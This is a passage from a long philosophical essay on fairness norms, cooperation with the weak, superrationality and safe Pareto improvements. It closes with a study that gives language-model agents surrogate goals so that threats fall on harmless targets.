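Gloor admits that he cannot say exactly how far "don't be a jerk" reaches, but replies that much of ethics is similarly fuzzy. This reply is fair for clear cases like killing or breaking an agreement, but it helps less when people's goals concern the whole universe. If Anna launches her ships before making any deal, it is unclear whether she is pursuing her own goals, as anyone may, or showing contempt for Ben's. Settling the galaxies would frustrate his goal, but stopping her would frustrate hers. Respect for everyone's goals cannot mean that everyone gets what they want, so people also need fair procedures for deciding who gives way.

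Scanlon's theory has similar trouble with the word "reasonably". In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall describes a utilitarian who finds it self-evident that the rational aim is the greatest good. This utilitarian might reject any principle that prevented the best outcome. Scanlon would rule out this objection, because he allows people to reject principles only on behalf of individuals. But the utilitarian can ask why anyone should accept that limit, and will not be satisfied if the answer already assumes that fairness matters more than the outcome.

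The *non-identity problem* affects both theories. Parfit describes a community that chooses an energy policy which benefits its present members slightly but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive after a century would never have existed under a better policy, and their lives are worth living. The choice seems wrong, but it is hard to say who could complain, because nobody is worse off because of it.

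Parfit's remedy is to let people reject a principle because it would make things go much worse, even if no particular person would be worse off. This brings a view of better and worse outcomes into the theory of fairness. Gloor suggests looking at newly created people as a group. Suppose someone creates Cynthia, who will have a mediocre life, instead of Ali, who would have had a great one. On this view, they have not harmed Cynthia, but they have shown too little concern for the group's interests. Gloor admits that this is only a promising direction. The gap matters more for settlements full of people who are barely glad to be alive than for the worst futures, because people whose lives are worse than nothing can complain about having been created.

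### Does the case for such norms depend on moral anti-realism?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. A realist can reject Gloor's starting point by saying that happiness is good and suffering bad whether or not anyone has goals about them.

Gloor thinks this fits poorly with a common attitude to life goals. If one person longs to live forever and another does not, few of us would insist that one of them must be mistaken. Yet many people do insist on this when two people disagree about population ethics. The tension is real but not decisive, because the first two people are choosing for themselves, while a dispute about population ethics concerns what to do with other people's lives. Ngo suggested that an objective theory of what is good for people could also remove the tension by making their good depend partly on what they want.

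Ngo also commented that most of Gloor's arguments for minimal morality are consistent with having an axiology. He separated two questions that Gloor seemed to have conflated: whether an axiology is objectively correct, and whether it judges people's lives only by what those people want. Ngo could count pleasure as good for people who would prefer something else, and still regard hedonism as merely his own view. He could also follow cooperative norms towards people who are alive now, while using his axiology to decide what would be best for people who do not yet exist. Gloor agreed, and said that he was arguing only against an *objective* axiology and that personal axiologies are useful wherever cooperation leaves a question open.

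A person can therefore hold an axiology and accept norms that limit how they pursue it. Accepting such norms does not require anti-realism. As Parfit explains, Scanlon accepts that some outcomes are good or bad from an impersonal point of view, and that this can give people strong reasons to bring them about or prevent them. For example, Scanlon thinks that people who ignore the pain of animals are morally at fault. But he does not accept an outcome's badness as a ground for rejecting principles about what people owe one another. Parfit wanted to relax that rule, but still thought that a person could reasonably refuse a great burden even if imposing it would make the outcome better.

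Anti-realism does not guarantee such norms either. An anti-realist who cares only about reducing suffering may feel no obligation to respect Anna's plans. Under anti-realism, Ben cannot justify disregarding Anna's goals by saying they rest on a mistake about what is valuable. But a realist who is unsure whether their own values are correct has a similar reason for restraint.

The case for norms of fairness rests on the moral premise that other people's goals, or their standing to demand a justification, give us reasons that do not come from our view of the best outcome. A realist can accept this as a moral truth, and an anti-realist as a basic commitment. The premise is plausible, because without it a person's safety from well-meaning strangers depends on what those strangers think would be best. Someone who rejects it still has instrumental reasons to cooperate. These will usually be enough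 to stop Ben, since he can rarely be sure that nobody will find out or that his action will improve the future.

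## Reasons to cooperate with those who cannot repay or punish

Ben's practical reasons to keep his deal with Anna depend on what her group could do to him if it found out. A chicken, a person born 300 years from now or a digital mind on someone else's server can do nothing to him. If people cooperate only out of fear or in hope of repayment, the strong have no reason to spare such beings.

### Morality as mutual advantage

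Theories that base morality on self-interest have long faced this problem. The most influential recent such theory is David Gauthier's, from *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier imagines people who pursue their own ends and know how strong each person is. They can gain by working together, but each could gain more by cheating. It is therefore rational for them to become people who keep moral rules with others who do the same, since this lets them trust one another.

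Gauthier measures each party's concession as a share of the most it could gain over its fallback, and chooses the rules that make the largest concession as small as possible. In the earlier example, both groups had a fallback of 50. Under strict safeguards, Ben's group got 80 out of a possible 90, so it conceded 10 out of a possible gain of 40, or 25 percent. Anna's group got 90 out of a possible 95, so it conceded 5 out of 45, or 11 percent. Looser safeguards would have required Ben's group to concede 50 percent, and stricter ones would have required Anna's group to concede 44 percent, so Gauthier's rule selects the strict safeguards.

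Now suppose Anna's group controls everything and shares its planet with a herd of animals. The group gets 100 if it ignores the animals and 99 if it protects them. The animals cannot compensate the group for the difference, and they cannot make it worse off by refusing to cooperate. No settlement is better for Anna's group than its fallback, so the two sides have nothing to agree on.

Gauthier requires that nobody enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off, because people who were coerced beforehand would have little reason to keep the agreement. This reason does not extend to animals, since nobody needs them to keep an agreement. Critics point out that the theory could also leave severely disabled people and the global poor outside justice. The same reasoning applies to future people, who cannot do anything for or against us.

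Philosophers call this the Vulnerability Objection. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) examines a reply by Peter Vanderschraaf, who defends justice as mutual advantage. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf disputes the assumption that a society based on mutual advantage would protect only people who contribute. He later modelled how helping vulnerable people could become a convention. Such a convention might work if able people shunned anyone who refused to help. If helping left each of them 5 units worse off and being shunned left them 20 units worse off, each would do better by helping, even though the people they helped never repaid anyone.

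*Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* replies that such a convention is not mutually advantageous. In the example, every able person would be 5 better off if nobody expected help. On Hume's theory, the convention creates a duty of humanity but not of justice. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes two charges. The first is that mutual advantage *cannot* protect the vulnerable, and the second is that it does not *guarantee* their protection. Vanderschraaf's model answers the first, but the second is more serious for animals and future people, because the strong could just as easily settle on a convention of ignoring them.

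### Repeated dealings, changes of fortune and concern

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Brian Tomasik advises people to help those with other values whenever they can do a lot of good while giving up little themselves, and to stop if the others turn out to be uncooperative.

In his example, two clubs that promote rival text editors share a fair. An hour of general organising brings each club 10 signups, while an hour on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and its rival none. Each club counts a signup for its rival as half a signup lost. If both organise, each scores 10, and if both work on their booths, each scores 7.5. If only one organises, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20. At a single fair, each club therefore does better by working on its own booth, whatever its rival does.

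This changes if the fair returns. Suppose each club will organise only as long as the other always has done so. A club that cheats gains 10 this year but loses 2.5 at every later fair. On average, it gains nothing by cheating if the chance of another fair is at least 80 percent each year.

Repeated dealings do not protect animals, because animals cannot respond to mistreatment by withholding their help later. Tomasik says that the case for being nice is stronger when the other value system is more powerful, so it gives the weak less protection. Reputation can help animals somewhat, because people who see a company torment them may expect it to cheat its customers too. But this works only if the cruelty is visible and people with some influence dislike it.

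Those who are weak now may also gain power later. For example, a small political movement could eventually govern the people who now ignore it. Future people cannot punish the dead, but they can decide whether to continue or undo the projects the dead leave behind. This reason to cooperate does not apply to chickens, which will never gain such power.

A strong party might also meet a stronger one. Suppose a civilisation would gain 10 by destroying a weak neighbour and lose 1,000 by being destroyed by a stronger civilisation. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a stronger civilisation will spare it only if it has spared others, mercy is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 on average, more than the 10 it gives up. This argument works only if a stronger civilisation could find out how the first one treated its neighbour and would care.

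Tomasik also offers a reason that does not depend on power. With different genes or a different upbringing, we would have held other people's values, and we may yet come to hold them. Other people's beliefs are therefore some evidence of what we would believe if we were better informed. This supports giving some weight to unpopular moral views, but it helps animals only if someone holds a view that favours them.

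Concern for others is a more direct reason to cooperate with those who cannot repay or punish. Richard Ngo distinguishes between caring about others' welfare, caring about their ability to achieve their own goals, and deferring to them. He thinks that caring about welfare makes most sense towards beings much less capable than we are, such as animals and infants, while caring about goals suits our equals. Caring about goals gives strange results for people who do not exist yet, because their creators could make them want only easy things, such as for grass to be green. A reader replied that happiness has the same problem, since the creators could create people who become ecstatic over green grass. Ngo avoids this by counting some control over one's own life as part of welfare.

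Anyone who cares about animals already has a reason to spare them. But this reason does not apply to people who lack such concern, and contractarians have been wary of relying on concern for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Dimock's warning that people can be exploited through this concern if it plays a role in the bargain. She thought this especially likely for women, whom most cultures train from childhood to put others first.

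### Decisions that go together

Another argument for cooperation does not depend on repayment or on concern for the other party. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players choose once, in separate rooms, and never meet again. Each player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does.

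But suppose the other player reasons much as you do. Let q be the chance that the other makes the same choice as you, whichever choice that is. If you cooperate, your expected payoff is 3q. If you defect, it is q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better in expectation when 3q > 5 − 4q, or when q is greater than 5/7 (about 71 percent).

| Chance that the other acts as you do | Expected result of cooperating | Expected result of defecting |
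|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis *superrationality*. An exact copy of you, facing the same question, will reach the same answer, so you can only get 3 (if you both cooperate) or 1 (if you both defect). This reasoning doesn't require your choice to cause the other player's.

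Oesterheld (2017) explores the implications of this idea in the most detail, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He considers a long list of people, each of whom can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person on the list. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, and nobody knows their own position. If they all reason alike, someone who gives $5 can expect that the person before them has done the same. Giving is better if it raises the chance of receiving $5 by more than 40 percentage points, since 0.4 × 5 = 2.

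The same reasoning could protect a weak civilisation from a strong one. The strong one may itself be weak compared with others it has not met. If it decides to spare the weak one, this is evidence that stronger civilisations with similar ways of thinking will spare it too. Unlike the argument from reputation, this argument does not depend on others observing the decision.

However, whoever is at the top may have no reason to cooperate. If people know their positions on the list, the first person will keep the $2 because nobody is above them. The second person can foresee this and will also keep the money, and so on down the list. A civilisation that knows it is the strongest is in the first person's position. Oesterheld thinks it could still cooperate if it followed the policy it would have chosen before learning its position, an approach called *updatelessness*. But an agent that cares only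 about its results from now on would give something up and get nothing in return.

Helping someone brings this kind of benefit only if they reason superrationally too, so Oesterheld accepts that the argument leaves out animals, young children and adults who reject it. He cares about their welfare for other reasons. Animals could still benefit indirectly if some superrational agents want others to treat animals well.

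### Agents one will never meet

Oesterheld applies the argument to agents far beyond the observable universe. Several theories in physics imply that the universe is vast or infinite, or that there are many universes. If one of these theories is right, there are probably many beings who think about these problems as we do but have different goals. Some of us care about what happens in those distant places, and some of these beings will likewise care about what happens here.

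In Oesterheld's example, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. It can either reduce suffering a bit more, worth 1 to those who share its values, or create a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world that is already full of interesting things but contains a lot of misery, which she could relieve while giving up little of what she values. If their decisions are correlated, both do better when each helps the other's cause. Oesterheld argues that every participant should pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals to get the most from such cooperation.

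The Center on Long-Term Risk now calls this idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Its *Overview* lists papers up to 2025 but says the idea is not currently one of the Center's research priorities. There are three main replies to the argument.

**Causal decision theorists deny that correlation is a reason to act.** They hold that a choice is rational if it has the best effects, and cooperating has no effect on what a distant agent does. Whether or not that agent cooperates, the chooser gets more by defecting. Oesterheld reports a survey in which about 30 percent of philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20 percent gave the other answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with the causal view.

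Causal theorists can also point to cases where acting on a correlation seems foolish. Suppose a gene makes people both chew gum and develop throat abscesses, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Gum chewers die of abscesses more often, but giving up gum would only remove the protection. Oesterheld replies that the gene creates this correlation, whereas two agents who reason alike are answering the same question. The difference is real, but no experiment can show that it matters, because if two copies both cooperate and get 3, a causal theorist will say that either could have got 5 by defecting.

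**Real correlations may be weak.** When Hofstadter tried a game like this on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Of the six who cooperated, one had tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record that he had defected. Oesterheld agrees that the argument has little force between people on Earth, who differ a lot and usually know something about how others will act. He thinks that beyond Earth, the large number of agents makes up for weak correlations. If your cooperation makes each of a billion distant agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

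Whether a larger number of agents strengthens the case for cooperating depends on how many share each goal. Suppose everyone wants something different, and each act of cooperation helps one agent chosen at random. A larger universe then contains more helpers, but also more agents to help. If the correlation between your choice and other agents' choices is 1 percentage point, cooperating is worthwhile only if it does the recipient more than 100 times as much good as you give up. Now suppose there are 100 sets of values with a million followers each, and each act helps everyone who shares one set. If you cooperate, about a million more agents cooperate, and about 10,000 of them help your cause. If you pursue your own goals instead, about 10,000 more of the agents who share your values also pursue them. Even with weak correlations, cooperating is then better whenever it does noticeably more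 good for others than you could have done for your own cause.

**We know little about what distant agents value.** An approximate idea may not be enough. Oesterheld cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has almost all human values but does not dislike boredom, and so spends eternity replaying one perfect experience. Oesterheld answers that we do not know how common our own values are either, so we have no reason to favour them. He also thinks that studying evolution and culture can give us some clues, and that wiser successors may learn more.

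Because of this uncertainty, the argument has few distinctive consequences for now. Oesterheld mainly recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that future superintelligent AI systems reason well about decision theory. People have good reasons to do most of these things even if they reject the argument. It would be unwise to give up something important based on a guess about distant agents' values.

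### Does a sadist's wish count?

Oesterheld also imagines 20 sadists playing a donation game in which the payoffs are hours they may spend torturing a slave. In the version played for money, each player can either take $5 or give $2 to every other player. If each dollar becomes an hour and all the sadists defect, they get 5 hours each, or 100 in total. If they reason superrationally and all cooperate, they get 38 hours each, 2 from each of the other 19, or 760 in total. Cooperation among the players makes things far worse for the slaves, who have no part in the game.

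A theory of mutual advantage has no obvious objection to sadists who cooperate with one another to harm people too weak to resist. Gauthier and John Rawls both excluded spite and vengefulness from the bargain because they thought these feelings make cooperation for mutual benefit impossible and are therefore irrational. Critics reply that such feelings are common, so a theory that excludes them applies to far fewer people. The exclusion also doesn't fit this case well, because the sadists bear one another no ill will and cooperate perfectly.

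Contractualists can condemn the torture directly. A slave's objection to agony is much stronger than any sadist's objection to missing a pleasure, however many sadists there are. The sadist still has the claims that any other person has, such as a claim not to be tortured, but his wish to hurt others gives him no claim to a victim. Minimal morality can support the same conclusion, since respecting people's goals cannot include helping them destroy the lives of others.

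This protection depends on who counts as a party to the agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualism bases the equal status of persons on their capacity for rational agency, so it protects a weak person as fully as a strong one. But the University of Maryland lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)* argue that rational agents looking for rules would not give animals basic rights. If the sadist's victim is a dog, a contractualist needs another way to condemn the sadist, such as letting someone represent the dog's interests or treating cruelty as a separate moral fault.

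Consequentialists can easily include the dog, but many of them must also include the sadist's pleasure. Suppose torture causes 50 units of suffering and gives each spectator 1 unit of pleasure. A classical utilitarian would object if there were 10 spectators but not if there were 1,000. Ben, whose exchange rate is 1,000, would object until there were more than 50,000. Someone who cares only about suffering would always object. Other consequentialists could assign zero value to pleasure in another's pain, but they would have to explain why the pleasure's source matters when its intensity does not.

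In a compromise like Oesterheld's, the result depends on what everyone else wants. Suppose one participant in 100 wants the torture and 50 object to it just as strongly. If all have equal weight, the total is 1 − 50 = −49, so the compromise forbids it. If the other 99 were indifferent to the victims, the compromise would allow it. Even when torture is forbidden, a sadist who also likes music could gain by joining. One who wants only torture would have no reason to join, unless the others could offer him something like a convincing simulation in which nobody suffers.

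People may have to make concessions to a powerful sadist to prevent a war. Making them because he is powerful would not show that his wish has any moral weight.

### Norms in layers

In his draft *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) suggests that the strongest beings we know of may be subject to the norms of stronger ones. He sees no sharp line between morality, law and custom. On his account, a society's moral norms are roughly the patterns of praise and blame its members would follow if they corrected simple mistakes. Powerful people and groups have more influence on these norms.

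Communities can exist inside larger ones, so norms can form layers. A family has its own rules but is part of a society, which is part of humanity. At the top, Bostrom imagines a "cosmic host", the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the universe. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the creators of simulated worlds or a god. They could develop shared norms by meeting, by caring about one another's disapproval or by reasoning that their decisions are correlated.

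Bostrom compares our position to that of a worker in a company. Only the junior manager deals with the worker, but the senior manager's wishes affect what the junior manager does, so the worker has reason to pay attention to both. Similarly, humanity should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, promote cooperation and be modest about its own demands. He suggests rescuing a bumblebee that strays into the house as a way to cooperate "with the great unknown". He does not think this commits anyone to calculating the value of all bees and devoting their life to them.

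Bostrom himself raises the objection that if the powerful shape morality, the weak may have no protection from them. He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for example when one elite group makes a deal with ordinary people to defeat another. People who care about the weak can also use their influence and resources to help them, and higher norms may require some care for them. He adds that our word "wrong" may refer to what our own norms condemn, so abusing the powerless might be wrong even in a society whose norms allowed it. But this point about meaning would not stop anyone in that society from abusing them.

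The proposal also depends on guesses about beings that may not exist. If they do exist, their norms might protect only those powerful enough to matter to one another, as in Gauthier's theory. Bostrom argues that a future with no concern for the weak seems much bleaker than one with some, and that even a small chance of cosmic cooperation justifies some investment. That is a sensible reason for small acts of kindness like rescuing the bee. But because we can only guess what cosmic norms would require, it is a poor reason for larger sacrifices, such as securing resources and later placing them under the control of those norms, as he tentatively suggests.

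## Bargaining commitments that limit the damage of conflict

When Alice threatens to harm animals Bob cares about and he refuses to give in, the animals suffer for a dispute they have no part in. Norms that protect the weak help them only if Alice follows those norms. Bob may be able to protect them without relying on her goodwill by changing what his own side cares about when it bargains.

### Giving threats a harmless target

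A *surrogate goal* is a harmless extra goal that Bob gives his agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what he really cares about. In the earlier example, Alice demanded 20 and would lose 5 by hurting the animals, which Bob counts as a loss of 100. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent answer such demands and makes it care as much about Alice burning 5 units of her own money as about her hurting the animals. She can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in 30 percent of the time, she gains 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 on average, the same as before. Bob still pays 20 when the agent gives in, but he loses nothing when it refuses, so his average loss falls from 76 to 0.3 × 20 = 6.

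| Chance that the agent gives in | Alice's average gain from either threat | Bob's average loss if she threatens the animals | Bob's average loss if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 84 | 4 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 76 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 52 | 12 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

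It works only if Alice believes in it. If she suspects that the agent does not really mind the burnt money, she will threaten the animals as before.

She must also lose the same amount from burning the money as from hurting the animals. If she had to burn 6, her average gain would drop to 1.8 and she would go back to threatening the animals. If she had to burn only 2, her average gain would rise to 4.6. Threats would then benefit her on average whenever the chance of Bob giving in was above about 9 percent, instead of 20 percent, so Bob would receive more of them.

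Finally, the agent must give in as often as it did before. Bob will be tempted to make it refuse more often, because refusing threats to burn money reduces his losses, whereas refusing threats against the animals increased them. But if the agent gave in to only 10 percent of threats to burn money, Alice would lose 2.5 on average by making them, so she would go back to threatening the animals.

### Improving a game without predicting how it will go

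Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), a change to how the parties bargain. An SPI guarantees that, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained, no party ends up worse off and at least one sometimes ends up better off.

Ordinary deals are harder to reach because the parties must forecast what would happen without one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. In one version, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 3 to each on average. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 and turns down the coin toss. Either might also pretend to be confident to get better terms.

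The basic theory comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In its main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an empty desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament hands the decision to a commission of experts, whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim. Raising an army is therefore better whatever the other country does, so both commissions will raise one. The remaining choice, between demanding and yielding, has these payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

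| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments do not know how their commissions will play this game, and war is possible. Suppose they instruct the commissions to raise no army, send only the country's leader to make any demand, and treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The parliaments could pay the commissions according to these numbers. The commissions then face the same table as before and should make the same choices. But when two unarmed leaders make the same demand, no war follows, and the result is really worth 1 to each country. Every other outcome keeps its old value.

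If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in 16 and each country would get 0.75 on average. Under the new instructions, each gets 1. If the commissions made demands half the time, the new instructions would raise the average from 0 to 1. The parliaments can see that the change is safe without knowing how often the commissions would make demands.

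Each parliament must order the harmless version only if the other parliament has given matching instructions. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. A suitable instruction is "if their instructions match ours, play the harmless version; if not, raise an army and demand the desert". Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that neither side can gain by departing from such instructions, as long as the default gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

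The argument needs two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change their play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs.

Both assumptions are mild, but either can fail. If the commissions can make further commitments of their own, or meet repeatedly, a move that looks worse in a single game may become sensible. Names can also affect how a game is played. A commission that knows nobody will die may make bolder demands, even if its pay still depends on the −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects decisions belongs in the description of the game. The theorem then holds, but two real situations may seldom count as the same game.

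Some SPIs require only one party to commit. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 always does best by stealing, so Robot 2 guards the resource closely, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner can forbid theft and make the robot value each remaining outcome as it would have valued the matching outcome with theft. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource, and each owner ends up at least 1 point better off whichever projects the robots work on. Bob can likewise adopt a surrogate goal without asking Alice to commit to anything.

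Robot 1's owner could use the same power more selfishly, by committing the robot to the project they prefer and expecting the other robot to follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that people often resist commitments that leave them worse off, out of a sense of fairness or to protect their reputation, but have no such reason to resist an SPI. This is plausible, but it does not show that an SPI is the best commitment available. DiGiovanni describes this as a gap in the justification, which Oesterheld himself pointed out, because an SPI is certain to beat a particular default but not every alternative to it.

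### Paying an outsider to make conflict harmless

Changing a commission's instructions works only if the original game offers some harmless outcome that can stand in for war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for improvements in games without such an outcome. In their *token games*, the parties first bind themselves to turn each combination of symbolic moves into particular real actions and payments. They then choose their symbolic moves, for example by writing them on paper.

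In the game of Chicken above, the drivers could commit to swerve whatever they write. If only one writes "dare", the other pays that driver 2, which gives them 5 and 1 as before. If both write "dare", each must lose 12 and end up with −9, because they might dare more often if it were less risky than in the original game. Destroying the 12 would waste as much as a crash, so they sell an outsider the right to collect it from each of them in that case. If the buyer expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six, both will do so one time in 36, and the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers share that price whatever happens later.

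The buyer needs to estimate how likely a clash is and can lose money on the bet, but the drivers do not need to agree on that likelihood. The buyer must also be unable to influence the drivers, and the drivers must not learn the price before they play, since it might reveal what others expect of them.

If there is a willing buyer, an SPI exists in almost any game where some outcomes have a higher total payoff than others. No SPI exists when every outcome has the same total, as in a dispute between two agents with a spite weight of 1.

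Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player, with random payoffs. Letting the players pay each other made SPIs much more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. It also tended to make choosing between SPIs harder, because payments give the players another surplus to divide. Real disputes do not have random payoffs, so the experiment compares the methods but does not show how often they would work in practice.

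### Compared with refusing threats or agreeing on what is fair

Bob could instead commit his agent to refuse every threat. He would lose nothing if Alice made no threat, but 100 if she made one anyway. If he would certainly face a threat under a surrogate goal and lose 6 on average, refusal is better only if it stops Alice more than 94 percent of the time. Committing to refuse also gives Alice a reason to punish him for making the commitment, as Baumann warned. A surrogate goal leaves her as well off as before, so she has no reason to oppose it.

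Some people will find this leniency towards an extortionist hard to accept. A surrogate goal does nothing to stop Alice from collecting money she has no right to. It is meant to protect the animals if better protections, such as law and deterrence, have failed.

A shared standard of fairness would achieve more than either policy, because parties who accept the same terms have nothing to fight about. But the parties may disagree about which standard to use, and SPIs don't require them to agree on one. In the earlier dispute, where two equally strong parties both demand 60 out of 100, neither has to lower its demand or admit that the other's is fair. They can agree that, if their demands clash, they will draw lots for the whole prize, with the same odds of winning as in a war. Each then gets 50 on average, instead of the 35 it would get from war.

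If the parties disagree about the odds, they could agree to accept the outcome of a simulated war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup" as historical precedents. In counting coup, warriors of some Native American peoples won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. But the simulated fighters might suffer, as in Tomasik's example of an AI that plans for war.

The parties to a dispute may still need to agree on which safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to use, since there may be several and they can quarrel over the choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

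### What agents can guarantee by reading each other's programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution to the selection problem. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. Unlike the parliaments in the desert example, which had no idea how likely war was, the players have estimates, and each chooses whatever looks best on its own estimate, which may be wrong.

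In one example, two AI assistants must arrange a meeting for their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each employer may think the other's assistant will probably yield to a firm demand, and so program their own to always insist on the slot they prefer. If both do this, the meeting doesn't happen.

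A program that can *renegotiate* avoids this result in four steps:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it follows its original plan.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their original plans.
3. If some other outcome would be better for one side and no worse for the other, each program names a set of such improvements that it would accept.
4. If the two sets overlap, the programs carry out an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they follow their original plans.

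An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. Here, slots 1 and 2 are efficient. The *Pareto meet minimum* gives each party the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. Slot 3 provides this payoff, which is 1 for each employer. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player is always willing to submit a program that guarantees both players at least this much. In effect, neither does worse than if it had conceded everything.

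If the first employer's program offers slot 3 as a fallback, the second employer gets 1 from it, the same as from accepting slot 1, so it has no new reason to hold out. But suppose the program also offered an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each employer. If the second employer would otherwise have accepted slot 1, it now has a reason to refuse and wait for the lottery, which could leave the first employer with 2 instead of 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that fear of such losses may lead players to stop at the Pareto meet minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

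The same method would help Bob when a threat fails. Alice's game has two efficient outcomes. Either she makes no threat and both get 0, or he gives in, and she gains 20 while he loses 20. Her Pareto meet minimum is therefore 0 and his is −20. If he refuses, their programs can agree that he will destroy 20 of his own resources and that she will leave the animals alone. He then loses 20 instead of 100, and she loses nothing instead of 5. The resources are destroyed because if she received any of them, she would gain even from a failed threat and would have more reason to make one.

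The guarantee's value depends on how bad conflict would be. Suppose two agents could divide a prize of 100. Each agent's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing, so its Pareto meet minimum is 0. If war would leave each with −50, the guarantee makes each 50 better off. If war would leave each with 35, the guarantee adds nothing, because each already gets more by fighting than by conceding everything. The result is therefore most useful against catastrophic conflicts that could become s-risks, and much less useful against conflicts that only waste resources.

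The assumptions are demanding. Each program must be able to read the other exactly, and both players must know all the payoffs and choose their programs independently. They must also share a rule for choosing among the outcomes that both accept, although neither has a reason to prefer one rule to another. A player who expects the same payoff with or without renegotiation must choose to allow it.

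The players must also be certain that nobody will treat them more harshly for being willing to renegotiate. That certainty is reasonable if a program offers its fallback only to agents that do not bargain harder in response. But an agent might use a cruder test and bargain harder against every opponent that uses SPIs. DiGiovanni also reports a flaw in the published algorithm, which offers its fallback so freely that an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but he had not yet confirmed that formally.

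### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give a surrogate goal to agents built on language models, even though such agents have no list of payoffs that Bob can edit. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading damaging rumours about David, a restaurant owner, unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same sum of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, which the agent should ignore.

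The researchers compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples, so that it answers threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats.
- **A three-step procedure** asks the model whether a message contains a surrogate threat, has it translate any such threat into the ordinary version, and then has it answer the translation.
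- **A trained translator** improves the three-step procedure by fine-tuning a model for the translation step.

The three steps happen in separate conversations. When the model decides whether to give in, it sees only a threat to spread rumours and does not know that the real threat is harmless. If it did know, it might refuse more often, and threateners would then have a reason to threaten to spread rumours again.

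For each scenario, the researchers took 20 answers from the model and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. A model with a well-made surrogate goal should behave as usual in these cases.

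| Method | Match between answers to surrogate and ordinary threats | Average change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 if the model did not reason step by step |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
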